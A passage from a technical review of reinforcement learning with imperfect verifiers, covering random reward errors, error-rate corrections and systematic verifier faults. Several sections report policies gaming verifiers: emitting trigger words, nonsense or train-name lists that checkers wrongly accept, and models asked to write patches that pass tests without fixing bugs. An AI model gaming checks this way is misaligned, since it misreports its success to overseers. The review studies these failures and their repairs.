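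Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips in most detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. Without flips, the average reward over two evaluations late in training was 0.890. The loss was below one point at every tested rate up to 20%, 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval covers only variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems, so the result doesn't establish that 20% is safe. The best scores of the runs were 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%.

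Even at a 50% error rate, where the test results carry no information on average, the best score was 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The errors did not affect the 0.25 penalty for failing to put the program in a code block, so some of the improvement in every run may come from better formatting.

Heavy noise made the policy less reliable on a single attempt without reducing the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts. With 40% of groups flipped, the policy solved 75.6% of problems in one attempt, compared with 81.4% for the clean baseline, but both solved 89.4% when given 16. In a small test on graduate-level science questions, using an algorithm related to GRPO, accuracy rose from 54.0% before training to a best of 60.0% with correct rewards and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped. Each of those settings had only one run.

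In another series of runs, each group had one chance of having all its passes turned into failures and a separate chance of having all its failures turned into passes. If only one change was made, every program in the group got the same reward and the group produced no update, while making both changes reversed the advantages. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probabilities of normal, reversed and zero advantages, so Plesner and colleagues warn that this series can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

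A mistake in an answer key also affects a whole group, but it doesn't reverse the rewards. Suppose the key for 17 × 24 wrongly gives 398. The verifier rejects 408 and accepts 398, but it still rejects 418 and 308. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* notes that a label influences training only if the current policy can produce responses that match it. If the policy never answers 398, every reward is 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the same wrong answer each time it returns to the problem. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their results don't cover this case.

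### Why do the losses differ so much?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found greater tolerance than the theory suggests. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped 40% of the verdicts at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Training collapsed when they flipped 50%.

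A useful comparison across experiments is the share of the normal improvement that survives the errors:

| Experiment | $J$ | Before training | Correct rewards | With errors | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad, code, 3B | 0.7 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 73% |
| Rad, code, 3B, false negatives only | 0.3 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 40% |
| Plesner, code, 8B, one response at a time | 0.8 | 48.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 91% |
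| Plesner, code, 8B, whole groups | 0.6 | 48.7 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 99% |
| Plesner, code, 8B, whole groups | 0.2 | 48.7 | 90.0 | 81.7 | 80% |
| Lv, mathematics, 7B | 0.2 | 5 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 95% |

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses for some models. They used Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and flipped each verdict separately. The table shows final accuracy. The corrected results use a method described below.

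| Model and benchmark | Correct rewards | $J = 0.7$ | $J = 0.7$, corrected | $J = 0.3$ | $J = 0.3$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

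At $J = 0.3$, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, so neither $J$ nor model size predicts the drop by itself. Several differences in training probably contribute to the gap.

One difference is the training budget. In the main experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the policy saw each problem about 33 times. When rewards were flipped for 20% of groups, it got the right signal about 26 of those times and the reverse about seven times. Rad and colleagues trained for only two passes over a much larger dataset. Errors could still average out across different problems, but the policy had little chance to correct what it learned from a wrong verdict on a particular problem.

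With a KL penalty, random errors can lower final accuracy however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the end point is strictly worse when the penalty is fixed, so the "rate, not fate" result applies only to training without a penalty. For Dr. GRPO or PPO, shrinking the reward difference to $J$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy solves it more than 99.9% of the time with a perfect verifier, 99.6% at $J = 0.7$, 83% at $J = 0.3$ and 40% at $J = 0.1$. At this value of $\beta$, the penalty could explain large losses for a very poor verifier, but not the 13 points that Qwen3-4B lost at $J = 0.7$.

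Rad and colleagues show that the penalty also replaces the sharp change at $J = 0$ with a gradual one. With the penalty, an uninformative verifier leaves the policy at the reference model's accuracy, and a misleading one lowers accuracy below that level but not to zero.

Clipping complicates these calculations. Rad and colleagues show that it doesn't change the average update direction when the steps are small. But Plesner and colleagues took several gradient steps on each batch, and they note that the factor $1-2f$ is exact only for unclipped updates. Reversing an advantage changes which tokens clipping affects, so a reversed update doesn't exactly cancel a normal one. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping made noisy training more stable but did not remove the effect of the errors.

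The result of Lv and colleagues depends on the model and task. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for typical reasoning phrases, such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers, and it scored more than 70% on mathematics. Almost any reward that encouraged step-by-step reasoning might therefore have produced most of the gain. The same possibility arises when such models improve with completely random rewards. Lv and colleagues explain the tolerance they found similarly, arguing that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning.

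PPO's critic may also have helped by averaging out some of the errors. None of these experiments trained the same model with both algorithms on the same errors, so they don't show how much this matters.

Lv and colleagues also used the phrase reward with learned reward models. On open-ended tasks, they added it to a noisy reward model's scores to compensate for good responses the model had underrated, and this improved the policy's performance. The method relies on the phrases continuing to accompany good reasoning, which is less certain once the policy earns a reward for writing them.

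### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula can remove their average effect on the reward. It comes from research on classification with mislabelled data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use it too. It replaces the verifier's reward $\tilde r$ with

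$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{\text{FP}}}{J}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a correct response and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one. Individual rewards are still noisy, and dividing by $J$ increases the noise.

The backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another leaves the standardised advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors add. In the example, at a success rate of 50%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, and subtracting the 0.255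 due to errors leaves the true variance of 0.25. In small groups the estimate can be negative, so they set a minimum value for it.

In Dr. GRPO, the subtracted constant cancels and only the division by $J$ remains. If all prompts have the same error rates, dividing by $J$ is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta J$ and increasing the size of every update. A developer who already tunes $\beta$ and the learning rate might therefore get much of the benefit without estimating error rates. If the rates differ between prompts, separate corrections could restore the balance between them, but El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of rates for the whole dataset.

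Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which reweights the log-probability gradients and requires only the false negative rate. One suitable choice weights accepted responses by $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ and rejected ones by $-(1-\delta_{\text{FN}})$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct response then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training pushes down only the wrong responses, which moves the model in the same expected direction as rewarding correct ones.

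These weights are the original rewards minus 0.8, which amounts to subtracting a constant baseline. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the uncorrected policy gradient already has the right direction in expectation, and the forward weights can only change its variance. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected GRPO. The forward version converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

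The correction raised accuracy in every row of the Dr. GRPO table, by 0.5 to 11.2 points. At $J = 0.7$, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained on correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, helping the model generalise. But the correction can at best restore the expected gradient of correct rewards, so the baseline run with correct rewards may instead have been poorly tuned or unlucky.

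They also tested the correction with learned reward models, turning each score into a pass or a fail. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2% with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. On programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, which left little useful signal for the correction to recover. It added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for another.

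One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. For GRPO, they tested the backward correction without the new estimate of the standard deviation. With one reward model, this version reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 76.5% without any correction. They describe the drop as confirmation that the new estimate is necessary, but by their own algebra, this version gives the same advantages as no correction. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, the gap of 3.7 points is variation between runs. The full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points over no correction.

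All these corrections assume that $J$ is positive and that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. They also require reliable estimates of the error rates. To estimate these rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,500 problems with known answers, and created wrong solutions by changing numbers in half of the correct ones. Their bound implies that the resulting estimate of $J$ could be off by about a fifth.

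It is less clear whether those rates apply during training. AceMath-7B-RM had a $J$ of 0.59 on this test, compared with 0.46 for the other mathematics reward model. Yet under uncorrected Dr. GRPO, both policies did better when trained with the other model. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with it and 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM. Correct solutions with altered numbers may be easier or harder to catch than a policy's own mistakes, which change as the policy learns.

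## What happens when a verifier's errors follow a pattern?

If a checker rejects 0.5 because its answer key has 1/2, a policy can learn to avoid the error by writing fractions. A test suite that has no empty-list test accepts programs that crash on an empty list, so the policy can earn the reward without learning to handle that case. Egashira, Vero and colleagues call such errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Unlike random errors, they depend on the content of the prompt and response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

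A verifier with systematic errors has no fixed error rate. Its false positive rate depends on which wrong responses the policy writes:

$$\delta_{\text{FP}}(\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\big(\text{verifier accepts } y \mid y \text{ is wrong}\big)$$

If a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, its false positive rate $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ starts at the share of wrong responses that contain the phrase. Training can then raise this rate to 1 without any change to the verifier, and the Youden index $J$ changes with it. According to the theory of random errors, training lowers accuracy only if $J$ is negative. A verifier that never rejects a correct response has $J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FP}}$, which can't be negative, yet training with it can destroy a policy's ability to do the task.

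### When do accepted errors crowd out correct answers?

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways: correctly, with probability $g$; wrongly but in a way that the verifier accepts, with probability $h$; or wrongly in a way that it rejects. Both accepted answers get a reward of 1. The growth rate of logits in Shang and colleagues' simplified policy then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{g} = (1-g-h)\,(h-g)$$

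The more common of the two accepted answers therefore gains probability relative to the other. If the policy gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the accepted error 5% of the time, the correct answer's logit grows four times as fast. If the accepted error starts at 30% instead, its logit grows faster than the correct answer's.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a more general condition, which allows for features that responses share. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of giving a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response. With exact gradients and no false negatives, the share $q$ of accepted responses that are wrong grows when

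$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

For three unrelated responses, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so the tipping point is one half, as in the example. Features shared between responses can move this point. If the weight change that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more, the first term is positive, and accepted errors become more likely relative to correct responses however rare the errors are.

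Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always earned the reward. They first fine-tuned the model on equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

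### Delay, plateau and collapse in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues compared many kinds of verifier error on one task, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the true answer, so they could introduce errors into the verifier and still measure real progress. They trained two models for up to 500 steps using GRPO with DAPO's loss. Each step used 64 new problems and four responses per problem. The table gives the share of new problems that each policy solved in a single attempt.

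| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
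| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the rejection of one format mostly delayed learning. The policies stopped using the rejected format and then learned almost as well as with the accurate checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can recover this way only if the checker accepts some form of the correct answer, so it learns nothing in a subject where the checker rejects everything.

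Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. The false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so nearly every response in a group got a reward of 1 and the advantages fell to zero. PPO would probably stall too, because its critic would learn to predict a reward of 1 for every response.

The two keywords had very different effects because policies learned different behaviour with each. Policies that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked through the problems. Policies that learned to write "python" produced Python-like code and then made up its output, since nothing ran the code. These policies lost the ability to solve the problems, even though the checker accepted every correct answer throughout and $J$ never fell below zero.

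A verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm than one with a higher rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of errors that their verifier accepted by allowing near misses only above the true value, or only below it. The policies were worse than those trained with the two-sided range, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The effect also depends on how consistently the verifier rewards an error. When "python" triggered the false reward only 80% of the time, learning was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policies did not exploit the word at all. A possible reason is that advantages compare each reward with the policy's average, and a wrong response that receives 0.5 on average falls below that average once the policy solves more than half of the problems.

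The overall pattern was similar with Dr. GRPO, with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and across three random seeds. However, the same fault did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and so had results that matched those with the accurate checker.

### Which triggers does a policy pick up?

To predict the damage, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of a trigger before training. The first is how often the policy already produces it. The second is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get with an accurate checker. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct responses.

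They trained OLMo with 51 different three-token phrases as triggers, one run for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
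| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

Rewarded phrases that appeared with correct work spread and caused performance to plateau. Those that appeared with wrong work either died out or caused performance to collapse, depending largely on how common they were at the start. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering.

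*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, summarises the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name these two factors but do not multiply them, and the examples fit a product only loosely. A trigger with a product of −0.008 was harmless, but doubling the product to −0.017 led to total collapse, while positive products of very different sizes gave similar plateaus. It is safer to treat the sign of the conditional advantage as a guide to the kind of failure, and the initial frequency as a guide to whether a harmful trigger will spread.

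The simplified policy above suggests that frequency matters because correct answers and false positives earn the same reward, so whichever is more common grows faster. A trigger phrase has a further advantage that this policy leaves out, because the same few words earn the reward on every prompt, whereas each sum has a different correct answer.

### How do real verifiers err?

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o to judge which responses were correct. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. For example, a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

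Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that another rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of all correct answers. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation.

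Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors in a group of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) = 1.7$ independent ones. Errors clustered strongly for answers with fractions or square roots but hardly at all for answers with units. Differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the correlation.

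Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. The simple Python problems in MBPP have only about three tests each. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that 15.3% of the programs that passed these tests failed a larger set of about 105. But the larger set also had faults. Zhang examined every program that had earned a reward during one model's training but failed the larger set, and only 48% were definitely wrong.

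For larger programs, the measured rate of gaps in the tests depends on which model is used to find them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

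Models trying to solve the task exploit such gaps less often. Rajan also had a language model review 873 passing solutions from an open coding agent's training data, and it judged 6.9% of them wrong. Tests can also reject correct solutions. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found that this happened in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But on another test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The direction of error therefore depends on the verifier, although false positives from a language model are a special concern because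 text with no mathematical content can sometimes produce them.

### Training with real verifiers

False negatives slow training by removing useful comparisons. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked every response wrong in about half of the groups, while language models used as checkers did so in 35%. About 15% of groups therefore contained at least one correct response that the rule-based checker rejected, and the Qwen models learned nothing from these groups because all the rewards were 0.

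Xu and colleagues' choice of problems may have made the checker look worse than it usually is. They selected problems with low recorded success rates, and a rate can be low because a checker rejects correct answers. Developers who select training problems this way may collect the ones on which their checker fails.

A language model can recover some of the rejected answers, but it also gives the policy something new to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, using a hybrid verifier in which a language model rechecked any answer the rules rejected. They tried several models in this role, including a small reasoning model without special training, the same model fine-tuned as a verifier, and xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

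The precision and recall in the table come from responses that the rules had rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. The attack column gives the highest success rate among six types of meaningless or misleading answer.

| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Highest attack success | AIME 2024 score | Did the policy game it? |
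|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | 15.3% | No |
| Untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | 20.4% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 17.8% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | 21.7% | No |

The small model did better on the fixed test after fine-tuning, but it was a worse source of rewards. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to submit isolated symbols or long stretches of nonsense, which the fine-tuned model accepted.

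The untuned model was almost as easy to fool, but the policy never learned to fool it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, and chance may also have contributed. A training run in which the policy doesn't game the verifier is therefore poor evidence that the verifier is robust.

A deterministic checker can have the same problem if it checks too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right label to each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

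Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for about 500 steps, one with rewards from this checker and the other with rewards from a stricter version. The stricter version renamed the trains before applying the rule, so a list of names failed. For the copy trained with the original checker, scores on the two checkers diverged sharply at around step 250. By the end, that copy scored about 3.5 points higher on the original checker than on the strict one, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

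Helff and colleagues found similar lists in some released models' answers, including 184 of GPT-5 nano's answers to the 250 hardest puzzles. They describe the behavior as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but two of the three OLMo models trained this way never produced a list. The controlled comparison is better evidence, though it has only one run for each checker.

The gaps in MBPP's tests did much less harm. Zhang preregistered the design and criteria, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, in five runs with the original tests and five with the larger set of tests. Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on unseen problems the policies trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

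This result is less reassuring than it looks because the policies improved by only about two points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The larger test set also rejects some correct programs, so the experiment compares two flawed rewards. Still, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not rise, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps, and the results were similar with two other models.

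The puzzle and program results probably differ because a policy could reuse the verifier's error more easily on the puzzles. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each reward for it makes the policy more likely to do it again. The wrong programs had little in common. On the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. However, the MBPP experiment also used smaller models, and larger ones might find a more general way to exploit weak tests.

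### Why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts training poorly

As with reward models, training can lead the policy to produce kinds of responses that the verifier's test set doesn't contain. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier got better at judging ordinary mistakes, but its test set was a poor measure of how it handled nonsense, because ordinary models don't submit nonsense as answers.

A verifier's accuracy can also change during training without the policy learning to exploit its errors. In tests by Huang and colleagues, rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because the stronger models solved problems that had more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without a reference answer and correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison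 used different models rather than one policy at different stages of training, so it only suggests what might happen during a run.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a verifier's mistakes are scattered or share a feature. A fixed test set still helps exclude very poor verifiers. In one comparison Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. But in another experiment they cite, xVerify improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points, even though it was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test.

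Training rewards can't reveal the problem either. Moya and colleagues prove that training with the same verifier produces identical records under any two definitions of correctness that agree on every rejected response, even if one counts every accepted response as correct and the other counts many as wrong. Logging more of the same verdicts therefore can't help. Someone has to check a sample of the current policy's accepted responses in another way, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

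### What do repairs buy?

Rechecking rejected answers with a second verifier gives modest gains. Huang and colleagues used the untuned model for this, which raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, for the same role. According to Gupta and Joshi, it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer, but its false positive rate is unknown. That rate matters because a verifier used this way can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it adds false positives as well as correcting false negatives.

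Verifiers that give a direct verdict seem safer than those that reason in writing. In the attacks by Huang and colleagues, misleading text could steer the written reasoning towards the wrong verdict. Even some models with 72 billion parameters were easy to fool. Developers can also train a judge on attacks that have worked. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which this prevented collapse during GRPO, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time.

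Better tests help most when they close a gap that the model can exploit on many problems. Renaming the trains removed the incentive to list them, while replacing MBPP's tests with a far larger set barely changed the policy. Developers can find many gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and compared their results on the two test sets. This comparison predicted the problems on which training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual inputs to find ones it wrongly accepts.

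Tests added to repair a verifier also need checking. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the reference solution, so they would have replaced false positives with false negatives by rejecting correct code. Running every new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch filters out these faulty tests. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data.

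If an accurate check exists but is impractical to run at every step, occasional use may be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and an accurate one. Using the accurate one every tenth step largely turned plateaus into delays, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then gave every response the same reward, so the training steps it scored contributed nothing, and the policy learned only from the steps that were scored accurately.

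Spot checks can also guide the update. Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted responses and added a correction that made the confirmed errors less likely. They removed the part of the correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. For a small step with exact gradients, any probability taken from accepted errors therefore went to correct responses. On the digit task, plain GRPO had ended at 2.2% correct. With the correction, the policy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. The task had one obvious shortcut, so a few checks were enough to identify it. A verifier that accepts many unrelated kinds of error would probably require far more checks.

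## Why do some models improve when the rewards are random or wrong?

A verifier that gives rewards at random has a Youden index of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts no learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

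| Which responses get a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row came from the model itself. Shao, Li and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem, used the most common answer as the label, and kept only the problems where that answer differed from the answer key.

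Random rewards also improved performance when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded response.

Llama 3 and OLMo2 models barely improved or got worse with random rewards, but general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with wrong labels.

### How clipping can give noise a direction

When rewards are random, GRPO's expected update without clipping is zero. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it reinforces the rewarded responses and penalises the unrewarded ones, which are correct just as often. So even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, that does not explain the improvement.

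Clipping can change this when the policy is updated with several gradient steps on each batch. In these experiments, each batch of 1,024 responses was split into eight parts, with one step on each. By the later steps, the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one may be outside the clipping range, here 0.8 to 1.2.

If the ratio is above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from a positive advantage but keeps the downward push from a negative one. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. With $\mu$ for the average size of the upward push, the expected gradient for a token is

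$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gradient}] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but unevenly. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can pull this token back up after a fall but never back down after a rise. For a token at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024. Its probability can cross either limit, so it can be pulled back in both directions. Over many batches, tokens that were already likely should become more likely, which strengthens the policy's existing behaviour, good or bad.

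PPO uses the same clip, so the argument should apply to it too. The argument doesn't apply to training with one step per batch, as in the original GRPO experiments.

### A habit worth strengthening

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although nothing ran the code. Its responses were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

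Shao, Li and colleagues also induced the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This difference could explain why strengthening existing habits helps one model and not another. It also fits the earlier arithmetic experiments, in which rewarding the word "python" destroyed two other models' ability to do sums.

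The evidence that clipping causes the change is weaker. Random rewards produced no reliable gain when Shao, Li and colleagues removed the clip, but some unclipped runs still reached high scores. The researchers also avoided clipping by taking one step per batch, but this cut the number of updates to an eighth, so clipping was not the only difference. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in a February 2026 revision they make clipping the main explanation and state that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

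### Does the gain need clipping?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with almost the same settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and reached the opposite conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. The clip affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and successful runs reached roughly 70% however tight it was.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is less convincing than the experiment because, with random rewards, the unclipped part is noise with a mean of zero. A much smaller correction in a constant direction could still outweigh it over many samples.

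Clipping did affect the variety of the policy's responses, measured by entropy. With random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. But accuracy could improve in both cases, so a more predictable policy doesn't explain the gains either.

Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help policies that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the mean-centred rewards of the correct responses add up to $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random rewards reduce this sum by an amount $\Delta$, with

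$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

For a group of 16, the expected loss is 4 when half of the responses are correct and 0.94 when 15 are, so random rewards disturb strong policies less. But the expected loss always equals the entire original sum, so on average random rewards do not push a policy towards correct responses, however skilled it is. The formula can explain why strong policies train more steadily, but not why they improve.

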